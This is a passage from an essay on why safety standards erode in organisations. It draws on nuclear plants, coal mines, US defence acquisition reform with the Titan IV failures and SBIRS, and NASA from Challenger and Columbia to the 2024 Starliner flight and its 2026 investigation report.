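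American reactor owners also work under unusually close supervision. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the nuclear regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that those inspections affect what owners pay the industry's mutual insurer, and that the institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by leaking damaging information to the regulator. Hausman's explanation depends on this supervision, because a fault costs the owner money only if somebody will shut the reactor down for it. She also warns that an owner about to close a plant permanently has less reason to repair it.

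### Harm that is rare or falls on others

Coal mines show that the result can change when the danger is less frequent. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) followed 4,257 US mines, some of which passed between private owners and publicly listed companies. Comparing the same mine under different owners rules out many other explanations, such as the type of coal or natural ventilation.

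Under listed owners, miners produced 13.2 per cent more coal per hour. Violations also rose, mainly those that inspectors thought unlikely to lead to an accident, which went up by nearly 57 per cent. Gilje and Wittry infer that listed owners avoid reckless practices but accept more small risks of a terrible accident. Deaths rose about fourfold relative to the sample average, which supports their reading over the possibility that the extra violations were trivial, though deaths are rare enough that the exact multiple is uncertain. The changes came entirely in years when coal prices were falling and managers had most reason to fear for their jobs.

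Across more industries, *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) reports fewer injuries at listed firms than at comparable private ones, because journalists and regulators watch listed firms more closely. Both findings could be right. Federal inspectors already watch every coal mine, so a listing may add little scrutiny there. Journalists and inspectors can also count injuries more easily than spot a small increase in the risk of an explosion.

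The injuries in most of these studies are sprains, cuts and falls. An owner who tidies the floors and slows the forklifts will reduce these injuries without making a pressure vessel less likely to burst. At BP's refinery in Texas City, managers under pressure to cut costs removed money to replace a pressure valve from draft budgets two years in a row. Investigators concluded that the valve's failure contributed to the 2005 explosion, which killed 15 workers and injured 180.

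Small failures at nuclear plants are a closer measure of disaster risk, since a disaster has to start with one. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds that significant events became less frequent after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but that the proportion that grew into very costly ones did not change. On those figures, disasters should have become rarer roughly in step with smaller events, which gives some support to Hausman's use of everyday measures. But the safeguards had not become any better at stopping small failures from growing. The paper compared groups of only 25 events, too few to support firm conclusions about the worst accidents.

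Patient owners would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a test costs the valve company $200,000 a year and prevents an explosion that would otherwise happen once in a thousand years and cause $2 billion in damage. On average the test saves $2 million a year, ten times what it costs. But if the company is worth $100 million, its shareholders can't lose more than that, so the test saves them only $100,000 a year. An owner who plans to keep the company forever and cares only about money would still drop the test.

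*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) notes that taxpayers or society at large usually pay for a major nuclear accident, and Hausman accepts that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent one. A founder's controlling stake, or a share structure meant to shield a company's mission, can let managers wait longer for a return. Either arrangement protects people outside the company only if whoever holds the votes cares about them or the law makes the company pay for harming them.

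Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that injuries fell substantially when US states stopped employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming compensation. They attribute 14 per cent of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to these protections. Without them, employers could avoid the cost of an injury by firing the injured worker.

Some mine owners seem to need less oversight. When the mine safety agency closed or moved inspection offices, some mines ended up much further from their inspectors. Violations rose at those with listed owners but not at those that were privately owned. The difference between listed and private owners also appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters, where private owners were more likely to live among the miners' families.

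## The view that an expert customer keeps standards up: US defence acquisition reform

When a faulty valve destroys a rocket, the company that made the valve usually loses much less than the customer. The valve may have cost $50,000 and the satellite the rocket carried $1 billion. The customer therefore has a reason to insist on careful work even if the supplier's owners do not, but it must also be able to recognise it.

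On the expert-customer view, this ability preserves a supplier's culture. When the customer's own engineers read the valve company's test reports, the test engineer who refuses to sign has allies whom her manager can't overrule or pass over for promotion. If the customer lets those engineers go, her refusal still causes a two-week delay, but nobody outside the company will notice whether she signed. The view therefore predicts that a supplier's standards will slip after the customer cuts its engineering staff, even if the supplier keeps the same leaders, staff and owners.

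The US Air Force long bought its rockets and satellites as an expert customer. According to The Space Review, contractors did the hands-on work, while Air Force programme offices managed the contracts and ensured a thorough technical evaluation of the whole process. Officers changed jobs often, so the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre, supplied engineers who could stay with a programme for most of its development. In the 1990s the Pentagon cut back much of this oversight.

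### How the Pentagon stepped back

In 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defence secretary, invited the heads of the largest defence contractors to dinner. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that when he asked Aspin why they were there, Aspin said he would find out in about 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it. Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, then warned that defence spending, which had been falling for five years, would fall much further. Soon afterwards, Perry predicted that most parts of the market would shrink to a third of their mid-1980s peak, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*.

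The industry named the dinner the Last Supper. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The dinner may get too much credit for these mergers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* points out that mergers and sell-offs were already under way and that most of the guests understood the situation. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) also challenges the usual account. Whatever their cause, the mergers left the Pentagon with fewer suppliers, and even an expert customer has less influence over a supplier when it can't switch to another.

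On 29 June 1994 Perry, by then defence secretary, told the armed services to stop relying on military specifications. According to the Clinton White House's *New Ways of Doing Business*, 31,000 specifications and standards set out in minute detail how suppliers must make and test military items. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) blamed them for $300 hammers and 700-page contracts for chocolate-chip cookies, and put the expected savings at nearly $1 billion a year. Perry also wanted better technology, arguing in the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement* that the specifications had cut defence companies off from the rest of American business and left weapons with older components than new commercial products had.

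Specifications can also preserve knowledge that nobody remembers. A rule to keep a wire away from a metal edge may exist because a wire once chafed through. Engineers who know the reason can decide when to drop the rule, but the Pentagon was losing many of its experienced engineers at the same time.

The House of Representatives proposed cutting the acquisition workforce by 25 per cent, partly because simpler rules would need fewer people to apply them, and Congress settled on 15 per cent. The Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003) reports that the Air Force centre that buys rockets and satellites had 1,428 authorised posts for officers in engineering and management in 1992, but only 856 by 2003. The number of lieutenants, the most junior officers, rose from 76 to 315, or from about one post in 19 to more than one in three. The number of colonels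 and lieutenant colonels fell by 62 per cent, which left fewer senior officers to train the growing number of junior ones.

The Air Force also made more use of contracts that gave the supplier "total system performance responsibility". *Acquisition Reform Regimes on Their Own Terms* (Lewis, Hastings and colleagues, 2019) traces how this phrase changed from meaning that the supplier was responsible for making sure a system worked to meaning that the supplier controlled the programme as long as it met high-level performance requirements. Under the later meaning, the government had "insight, not oversight". Kelly Johnson had also wanted a small customer office at Skunk Works, but a small office can still employ people who understand the aircraft.

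### Where the reforms succeeded

Supporters of the reforms often cite the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. It suited the new approach well because the Air Force buys such kits in large numbers and can drop some on a test range to see whether they hit the target, so it doesn't need to supervise every step of their manufacture. A satellite is different because the first one built usually goes into service and can't be brought back for repairs.

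The cost per unit of weapons programmes grew by an average of 66 per cent in the reform period of 1994 to 2000, according to figures from the Institute for Defense Analyses that Lewis and colleagues cite. This was the highest average of the five periods in the study, up from 36 per cent in 1990–1993.

These figures don't clearly support the expert-customer view. Between 2001 and 2009 the Pentagon relied on contractors even more heavily, but average cost growth fell to 19 per cent. Most programmes spanned several periods, and the Pentagon wrote fewer than half of the 1990s initiatives into its main acquisition rules. A programme can also go over budget because its engineers are careful, so launch failures are a better measure of standards than cost.

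### Three Titans in nine months

On 12 August 1998, a Titan IV rocket carrying a spy satellite blew up 41 seconds into its flight. The accident board traced the explosion to electrical shorts and found damaged insulation on a wiring harness, according to SpaceDaily's *Titan Accident Report Released* (1999).

Two more Titan IV missions failed in April 1999. The Space Review describes the causes. On the first, workers had wrapped insulating tape over an electrical connector that was supposed to pull apart in flight. Two stages stayed partly attached, which left a missile-warning satellite in the wrong orbit. On the second, somebody had entered a constant in the flight software as −0.199 instead of −1.99, and nobody had tested the change. The upper stage made unnecessary manoeuvres, used up the propellant it needed to control its direction, and stranded a military communications satellite.

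Two commercial flights of Boeing's new Delta III rocket also failed in this period. The U.S. Air Force's *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999) puts the cost of the three Titan failures at nearly $3 billion.

The president asked for an explanation, and Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, led what became known as the Broad Area Review. The reviewers blamed poor engineering and workmanship and made 19 recommendations. Ellen Pawlikowski, then deputy director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, summarised the findings in *Mission Assurance* in 2008. She writes that the reviewers criticised changes that acquisition reform had made to mission assurance, the independent checking, testing and review meant to show that a launch will work. They also found that nobody was responsible for following a rocket's history from its design until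 it delivered a satellite to orbit.

Lockheed Martin commissioned its own review under Thomas Young, a former president of Martin Marietta. Young told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the team had found "too much emphasis on [reducing] costs", along with weak accountability and a loss of experienced staff. Warwick reported in Flight International that the team also criticised a recent decision to combine the product assurance and mission success functions. Boeing (1999) commissioned a similar review of its rockets under Sheila Widnall, a former Air Force secretary.

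The suppliers' standards slipped while the customer was stepping back, as the expert-customer view predicts. But the errors happened in the suppliers' factories and software offices, and Lockheed Martin had its own reasons to save money. The reviews can show that a stronger customer might have caught the mistakes, but they can't show that the mistakes happened because the customer stepped back.

### The restored checks

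The Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office brought back many of the older checks. The supplier and the programme office each examine the rocket, and a separate team that reports to the commander of the buying organisation examines it again. One commander, the head of the Air Force's space buying centre, must certify that the rocket and satellite are fit to fly. Formal reviews take place about six months before launch, one or two weeks before, and on the last day. By then the reviewers have certified more than 2,000 items. After the flight, the supplier and the Aerospace Corporation each study the data, even if nothing went wrong.

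Pawlikowski describes a case much like the test engineer's drifting reading, in which an engine bearing failed several acceptance tests. Aerospace engineers, working on the customer's side, concluded that the probable cause was a change to a weaker material, and that low gearbox pressure during an engine's first test firing had contributed. The Air Force set new limits for both, screened the engines due to fly, and had suppliers replace bearings where necessary.

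The Air Force also changed how it paid suppliers. Under the earlier contracts, it bought each launch at a fixed price, so every extra check cut into the supplier's profit. From 2006, a separate contract covered the supplier's costs for facilities, data sharing and staff, including those who carried out mission assurance. The supplier could then keep a permanent staff of inspectors without reducing its launch profit.

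This care costs money. Defense Science Board members worked through an example with 20 launches at $500 million each. If checks raise reliability from 90 to 95 per cent, they save one rocket on average, or $500 million. The customer could spend an extra $25 million on every launch and break even, with one more satellite in orbit.

The Atlas V and Delta IV rockets, which first flew in 2002, have an excellent record, but it does not settle whether they are more reliable than earlier rockets. Spires (2021), in *Assured Access*, counts 36 operational flights by 2011, all successful. The Air Force put the historical reliability of its launches at 94 to 95 per cent, and at that rate there is an 11 to 16 per cent chance of 36 straight successes. The count also leaves out a Delta IV test flight in 2004, in which the engine shut down eight seconds early and left a dummy satellite short of its planned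 orbit. If that flight counts as a failure, launches with the historical reliability would produce a record at least this good more than a third of the time.

The evidence has since become stronger. By 2019 the two rockets had flown more than 100 times. At the old reliability, the chance of no more than one failure in 100 flights is 2 to 4 per cent. There have been close calls, though. SatNews' *Air Force Space Command… Examining The Engine… (Launch)* (2012) reports that the Air Force opened an accident investigation into a Delta IV engine, although the satellite reached orbit.

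### Other reasons the rockets failed, and then stopped failing

The Titan IV was already being phased out in 1998. A Defense Department report blamed the failures partly on a "premature shift of attention" to the rockets that would replace it, according to Flight International. Ambitious engineers may prefer to work on a new rocket, and managers are reluctant to spend money on one with only a few flights left.

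The same thing had happened in the 1980s, when the government planned to move its satellites to the space shuttle. A Delta rocket failed in 1986 after an electrical fault cut off its engine. Eleazer's essay series *Launch failures* quotes the engineer who had reviewed the rocket beforehand, who called the quality the worst he had ever seen on a Delta. The programme had by then shrunk from 200 engineers to 30. A Titan 34D had failed the year before. According to another of Eleazer's essays, investigators lacked basic data on its engines because earlier successes had encouraged engineers to remove some of the sensors to save weight and money.

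These accidents happened long before Perry's order, when the Air Force still had its specifications and experienced officers. An expert customer was evidently not enough to protect a rocket that its owners were about to abandon. In a third case, Eleazer describes a programme office so busy briefing its new chief and debating other modifications that it didn't push for a simple inspection that would have revealed a fault in a repaired Atlas engine.

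The Titan IV was harder to build well because so few were made. The Air Force had expected Lockheed Martin's predecessor to make ten a year, but by 1994 the company was making about three, in several versions. A study that year led by Air Force general Thomas Moorman found the Delta more reliable, partly because it was simpler and flew often enough for engineers to find and fix its faults. In the early 1990s, the Air Force had also moved launches from its engineering command to its operational command and brought in officers from nuclear missile units. Several launch veterans told Spires that these officers relied too much on checklists.

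The later success has rival explanations too. The Atlas V and Delta IV were new designs, and the Delta's main engine had fewer parts than its predecessors. Crews prepared the rockets away from the launch pad, where the Titan IV had sometimes sat for many months while engineers fixed problems.

The last Titan IVs offer a fairer comparison because the rocket stayed the same as its retirement approached. Four of the first 27 had failed, including one in 1993, before the main reforms. After April 1999, Lockheed Martin launched the remaining 12 without a failure. At the earlier failure rate, the chance of such a run would have been about 15 per cent. This is some evidence that renewed attention can make a programme safer even near its end. However, Lockheed Martin had also adopted a plan to keep people with critical skills until the last launch, so the result also partly supports the workforce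 view.

### SBIRS and the government's lost engineers

The Space-Based Infrared System High (SBIRS High), a satellite programme that detects missile launches by their heat, shows more directly what happens when a customer no longer understands what it is buying. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, bid $1.6 billion for work that would most probably cost $2.4 billion. The programme had 18 key performance requirements, although experience suggested that more than four or five would constrain a manager too much. By 2002 its estimated cost had roughly tripled since the government awarded the contract, partly because officials kept adding requirements.

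Lewis and colleagues quote a former defence official's account of a meeting that year. The government's programme manager revealed that he had received no warning of Lockheed Martin's growing technical and cost problems, because the contract gave the company total responsibility for the system. The Federal Aviation Administration faces a similar risk when it delegates certification work to aircraft makers.

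The Defense Science Board and the Air Force's scientific advisers set up a panel to investigate SBIRS and other troubled space programmes. Thomas Young, who had led Lockheed Martin's review, chaired it. In 2003 the Young panel concluded that cost had replaced mission success as the main aim and that the government's ability to manage space programmes had "seriously eroded". The government had almost no engineers left who could weigh one requirement against another. Capable people had left because they saw little chance of success. Programme managers stayed for about two years on average, and some staff kept quiet about problems because they believed their superiors didn't want to hear about them.

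The panel called SBIRS "a case study for how not to execute a space program". It also cited an Aerospace Corporation study that found many more mission-critical failures in spy satellites developed after 1995 than in earlier ones.

Expert engineers could have told the government that the winning bid was too low, but they might not have changed the decision. The panel found that officials promoting a programme had strong reasons to keep its estimated cost down, and that independent estimates had not stopped them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, put more weight on the Pentagon's habit of starting more programmes than it could afford. Managers then have to keep defending their budgets, which makes it hard to plan well. On that account, better engineers would have helped SBIRS only if the Pentagon had also been willing to cancel another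 programme.

The people who made the case for expert customers tended to know each other, and some had a stake in the answer. Moorman, whose study had led to the new rockets, was vice-chairman of Lockheed Martin's review. Two senior executives of the Aerospace Corporation sat on the Young panel, which recommended that the government make full use of research centres like theirs. Lewis and colleagues also work at the Aerospace Corporation. They may all still be right, and few other people knew the programmes so well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent investigators would be.

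As president of Lockheed Martin in 1999, Peter Teets promised to put mission success ahead of cost and schedule. By 2003 he was on the customer's side, as the Air Force official in charge of military space programmes, and he used the panel's findings to rewrite their acquisition policy. The U.S. Air Force's *Report shows space programs improving* describes progress by the time of a follow-up review.

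### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

On 7 November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced another overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons, organised around speed. Hegseth wants the armed services to buy commercial products first, and to accept a weapon that meets most of their needs now instead of waiting years for one that meets them all. New "portfolio acquisition executives" each run a group of related programmes and can give up some performance to deliver sooner. They and their programme managers are supposed to stay in their jobs longer. Congress wrote the new posts into law that December, and in 2026 the services began moving programmes under them.

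In May 2025, Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its support from contractors, saying that this would remove duplicated work and save $300 million a year. The office oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions and reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary.

Leaders from across the political spectrum, not only Hegseth's supporters, share the complaint behind the overhaul. According to *The Myths of the Last Supper*, they agree that the Pentagon struggles to obtain modern technology and often can't buy munitions, submarines or aircraft at a reasonable price or on time. Delay can also be dangerous if it leaves crews with old equipment.

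GAO agrees that the system is slow. In June 2025 it reported that major programmes still in development were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. But it thinks the Pentagon should copy successful companies by building a basic version of a product, testing it with users and improving it in short cycles. It found that even programmes on the Pentagon's fast track often failed to do this. Short cycles need a lot of testing, so cuts to testing staff could slow the programmes Hegseth wants to speed up, unless the services and suppliers take over the testing and report the results honestly.

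Much of this resembles the 1990s reforms, which also favoured commercial products, fewer rules and fewer people at the centre to check the work. But total system performance responsibility took authority away from government programme managers, while the new plan gives them more. The plan's longer postings were also one of the Young panel's main recommendations. Aspin and Perry encouraged contractors to merge, but Hegseth wants to attract new suppliers and keep more than one source for important parts.

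The commercial market has also changed since the 1990s, when the Air Force expected private satellite companies to share the cost of new rockets but most of that business never appeared. According to Spires, American companies' share of the world's commercial launch market rose from 10 per cent to 64 per cent in the five years to 2017. A rocket that flies every few days for many customers gives its maker frequent evidence of what is going wrong, and the government can check that record before putting a valuable satellite on board.

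The overhaul is therefore more likely to work for cheap drones and guided bombs, which the services can buy by the thousand and test to destruction, than for a handful of satellites or a new submarine. Success with satellites and submarines depends heavily on whether the new executives have experienced engineers working for them. An executive with wide powers and a staff of lieutenants could question a supplier's figures no better than the SBIRS manager could.

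It will take years to find out whether the new system works, and a 2026 without visible trouble would be little evidence that it does. The first of the three Titan losses came four years after Perry's order, and the government grasped the extent of the trouble with SBIRS about six years after the contract began.

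## The view that safety standards slip by default: NASA from Challenger to Starliner

A year without accidents proves little about a launch programme's safety, but the people running it usually take it as good news. On the view that standards slip by default, this habit is enough to weaken a careful culture, even if nobody sells the company, appoints a cost-cutter or lays off the test department. Ordinary pressure to finish on time pushes people towards riskier work, and because most risky work ends well, they conclude that it was safe.

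If this view is right, reforms made after an accident will fade as memories do. NASA is an unusually well-documented test case. It lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, accidents that killed 14 people in all, and it reformed itself after each one. In 2024 it sent two astronauts to the International Space Station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, then decided not to risk bringing them home in it.

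### The O-ring record

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first. Under the original design, hot gas should not have damaged either ring, but it did. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for President Reagan, pieced together how this happened.

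| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten about 0.05 inch into one ring | Engineers blamed flaws in the putty that shielded it, and flights continued |
| February 1984 | Erosion in both boosters, up to 0.04 inch deep | Thiokol calculated a worst case of 0.09 inch, and noted that a ring with slightly more cut away had sealed in a test |
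| August 1984 | More erosion, and soot beyond a first ring | Engineers accepted the damage and flights continued |
| January 1985 | After three very cold nights on the pad, gas had passed a first ring and reached the second | Engineers wanted data on cold rings, but the work had low priority because such cold seemed unlikely to return |
| April 1985 | A first ring had failed to seal, and gas had eroded the second | NASA put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

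The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions and called the process normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from standards because nothing has yet gone wrong. The first acceptance matters most. Once engineers had decided that the joint could tolerate some erosion, they saw the next eroded ring as confirmation of their analysis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which compared the two shuttle accidents, likened the engineers' record of experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit larger and larger departures from the design.

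The accepted limit can rise even if the hardware isn't getting worse. Suppose engineers accept any damage up to the worst that a shuttle has survived, and the damage varies at random from flight to flight. The first flight sets the limit, which can then only rise. Over the next 23 flights, damage will exceed the previous worst and raise the limit 2.8 times on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/24).

Engineers also claimed a safety factor of three, because gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius and tests suggested that a ring would fail only after losing a full radius. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, objected that this misused the term. If a bridge is supposed to carry its load without damage and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

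A run of successful flights was weak evidence of safety too. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. A vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight would survive 24 flights 79 per cent of the time, and one with a 1 in 25 chance would survive them 38 per cent of the time. The 24 successes should therefore have shifted the odds between those two estimates by a factor of only about two.

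The night before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, forecasters expected a colder morning than on any previous flight. Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay, and 34 people discussed it by telephone for two and a half hours. The engineers could not prove their case. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he had no data to quantify the danger, but knew that cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers voted privately, without the engineers, and reversed the recommendation.

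NASA and Thiokol already had records containing better evidence, but nobody had assembled it. According to the Rogers Commission, rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates how clear the pattern would have been before the accident, because the Commission knew where to draw the line between warm and cold. Officially, NASA and Thiokol had little reason to look, because NASA had closed the joint issue in its problem-reporting system the month before the launch.

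Feynman compared flying with known O-ring damage to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this unfair, since someone playing Russian roulette knows the gun may be loaded. NASA's managers had an analysis for every flight, and each decision looked correct on its own. If that is right, replacing the managers with more honest or braver ones would not have been enough.

### Why work moves towards the limit

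In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a model of why this happens in so many industries. He pictured work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Past the first, the organisation runs out of money; past the second, the staff have more work than they can bear; and past the third, the work is no longer safe.

Managers move away from the financial boundary by asking for more output at lower cost, and staff move away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do the job. Both tend to push the work towards the safety boundary. People notice the financial and workload boundaries every week, in budgets and overtime, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they have crossed it.

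Backup systems make slipping standards harder to see. If the first O-ring leaks and the second holds, the flight succeeds and the astronauts notice nothing. Several groups can also use up the same safety margin without knowing it. At the valve company, a tester may shorten a test because the customer inspects the valves on arrival, while the customer may stop inspecting them because it relies on the company's thorough testing.

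Safety campaigns counter the pressures to cut cost and workload, but Rasmussen expected them to work only while they lasted, because those pressures continue. He preferred to make the safety boundary visible and teach people to recognise it. His model explains a lot with few assumptions, but it doesn't predict how fast an organisation will drift. He also drew support from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, so his examples left out organisations that faced the same pressures and stayed safe.

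### NASA's ageing technical culture

In *Inside NASA* (1993), the political scientist Howard McCurdy traced a slower change, using a late-1980s survey of the agency's professional staff along with interviews and historical records. The staff described an early culture in which engineers built and tested hardware themselves, distrusted anything untested, and saw failures on the ground as a normal way to learn.

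As the agency aged, paperwork and layers of approval multiplied, and more of the technical work went to contractors. Engineers who had once designed hardware now spent much of their time supervising contracts. They became less able to judge the contractors' work because they had learned to do so by doing such work themselves. McCurdy's account therefore combines slow drift with the workforce and expert-customer views.

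But a survey from the late 1980s can't measure the culture of the early 1960s. The respondents were remembering their youth, often with the Challenger accident fresh in their minds, and people who had left in frustration weren't surveyed. NASA's early record was also mixed. Its first headquarters office for reliability and quality had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963, and in 1967 a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA may have lost a strong engineering culture without ever having had an equally strong safety culture.

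### From Challenger's reforms to Columbia

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created a headquarters safety office within six months of the accident, but its head lacked that authority. In 1990, government auditors criticised the safety offices' dependence on funding from the programmes they checked, and NASA had still not ended it by 2003.

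Other safeguards weakened during the 1990s, as NASA tried to run the shuttle more cheaply. In 1996 it began handing daily operations to a single contractor and replaced "oversight" with "insight", the same change of words the Pentagon made. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. An advisory panel reviewed the contract in 1996 and found no unacceptable new risks. In 1999, after several close calls, another team warned that the programme was using past success to justify greater risk.

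Meanwhile, insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the heat-resistant tiles. Like the O-ring damage, these strikes violated the design requirements. NASA came to treat them as a maintenance problem, because workers always had to replace some tiles between flights. Foam from one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, came off on about 10 per cent of the flights with usable images.

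In October 2002 a large piece of that foam hit a booster. Managers gave the event a lower status than earlier ones and set a deadline for fixing the problem, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's next flight. On that flight, in January 2003, foam hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch.

Engineers at several NASA centres began work on the problem without waiting for orders, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board took this as a sign that the original technical culture had survived. The engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military cameras, but managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels. Managers also asked them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which they needed to find out how serious the damage was. As before Challenger, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA's normal rule required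 proof that it was safe. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation, but the board found a weak safety office and managers who had made up their minds about the foam strike before anyone had analysed it. The pressure to fly on a tight budget had persisted through changes of administrator and president in the 17 years between the accidents.

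Columbia fit the theory Vaughan had developed from Challenger well, but the two cases are not independent. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the accidents. The astronaut Sally Ride, who noticed "echoes" of Challenger, served on both investigations. Their experience helped them recognise the pattern, but it may also have made them more inclined to find it.

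"By default" also understates the role of deliberate decisions in the 1990s. The White House, Congress and NASA's leaders chose to cut budgets, staff and inspections, without intending to make the shuttle dangerous. The board held them partly responsible. Drift explains why those decisions looked harmless for so long. After Challenger, the shuttle flew 87 missions without a loss. At its eventual rate of two losses in 135 flights, the chance of a run that long was more than one in four.

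### What NASA changed after Columbia

Warwick reported that the board had "no confidence" that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. The board wanted a permanent change in who held power, modelled partly on the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes. NASA made three main changes.

In 2003 NASA opened its Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists can run their own tests and don't depend on the programmes for money. In 2005 it set up an independent technical authority under the agency's chief engineer, then soon moved much of that authority to engineering departments at its field centres. It also wrote a formal dissent procedure into its rules, so that an engineer who loses an argument can put the objection in writing and appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

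Two later launches gave early evidence of how the changes worked. In 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off parts of its tank. Their objections went into the record and reached the administrator, Michael Griffin, who overruled them. The two officials chose not to appeal, because the astronauts could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely.

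In 2009 an objection did delay a shuttle launch. A piece had broken off a fuel-system valve on the previous mission, and engineers could not say whether a similar fragment might puncture a pipe. A review meeting lasted most of a day and ended without approval, and managers postponed the flight by about a month for more tests.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three. The dissent in 2006 and the delay in 2009 are better evidence, but both happened while memories of Columbia were still fresh.

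### The Starliner test flight

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA decided to buy rides to the space station instead of owning the vehicles. In 2014 it gave fixed-price contracts to Boeing and SpaceX, so it would have a second way to reach the station if one company had to stop flying. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner had problems on both its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022, including thruster failures.

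The thrusters' history was much like that of the O-rings. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that they might exceed their approved temperature limits. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, later wrote that investigators of the two flights had often stopped before finding the cause, then applied a fix or accepted an "unexplained anomaly". NASA accepted the risk again for the crewed test and launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams in June 2024.

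Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward. Controllers recovered four of them and the capsule docked. Helium also leaked from seven of the eight manifolds that fed its propulsion system. After weeks of argument, NASA brought Starliner back empty in September. Wilmore and Williams, who had expected to be away for one or two weeks, returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

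### What the investigators found

In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to examine the flight. The team finished its report that November, and NASA released it on 19 February 2026 with many technical passages blacked out. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the section on the organisation drew on 66 interviews with people ranging from line engineers to senior managers. The team also used survey data.

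It named three organizational root causes. NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract and so knew too little about the spacecraft. Boeing had done inadequate systems engineering, the work of making sure all the parts work together, and had supervised its subcontractors poorly. NASA's Commercial Crew Program, the office that managed both companies, wanted two successful suppliers so much that it accepted more risk.

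According to a passage of the report quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, the contract barred NASA's engineers from giving feedback during key design phases, or from insisting that Boeing resolve the points they did raise. The capsule lacked the required number of backups for the engine burns that bring it out of orbit. According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), this flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

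NASA hadn't used all the access it had, either. *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 audit by the agency's inspector general, found that NASA never exercised its limited rights to Boeing's flight-simulator data. The auditors thought Boeing's long experience had made NASA overconfident. After the 2019 test, NASA had planned interviews to assess Boeing's workplace culture, but the 2026 report found serious problems in NASA's workplace culture too.

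Once Starliner was in orbit, many staff thought the leaders of the programme and of Boeing had decided early to bring the crew home in it. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes an interviewee who saw no point in objecting because one leader was "driving in one direction". Some thought the leaders' background in shuttle operations had influenced them. A damaged shuttle often had nowhere else to go, so accepting the risk of return could be the only choice. Starliner's crew, however, could wait at the station for another vehicle.

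Engineers also complained of having too little time to study data, and of meetings with shouting and no published agenda. People attended every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. Some felt they had to show Starliner was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. Engineers had faced the same reversal before both shuttle accidents.

Schedule pressure came from a launch date that was usually near but kept slipping. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. The delays gave engineers far more time than anyone had planned, but when a launch is always less than six months away, there is never a good time to start a year-long repair. The report found that this pressure had restricted efforts to reduce risk and worn people out.

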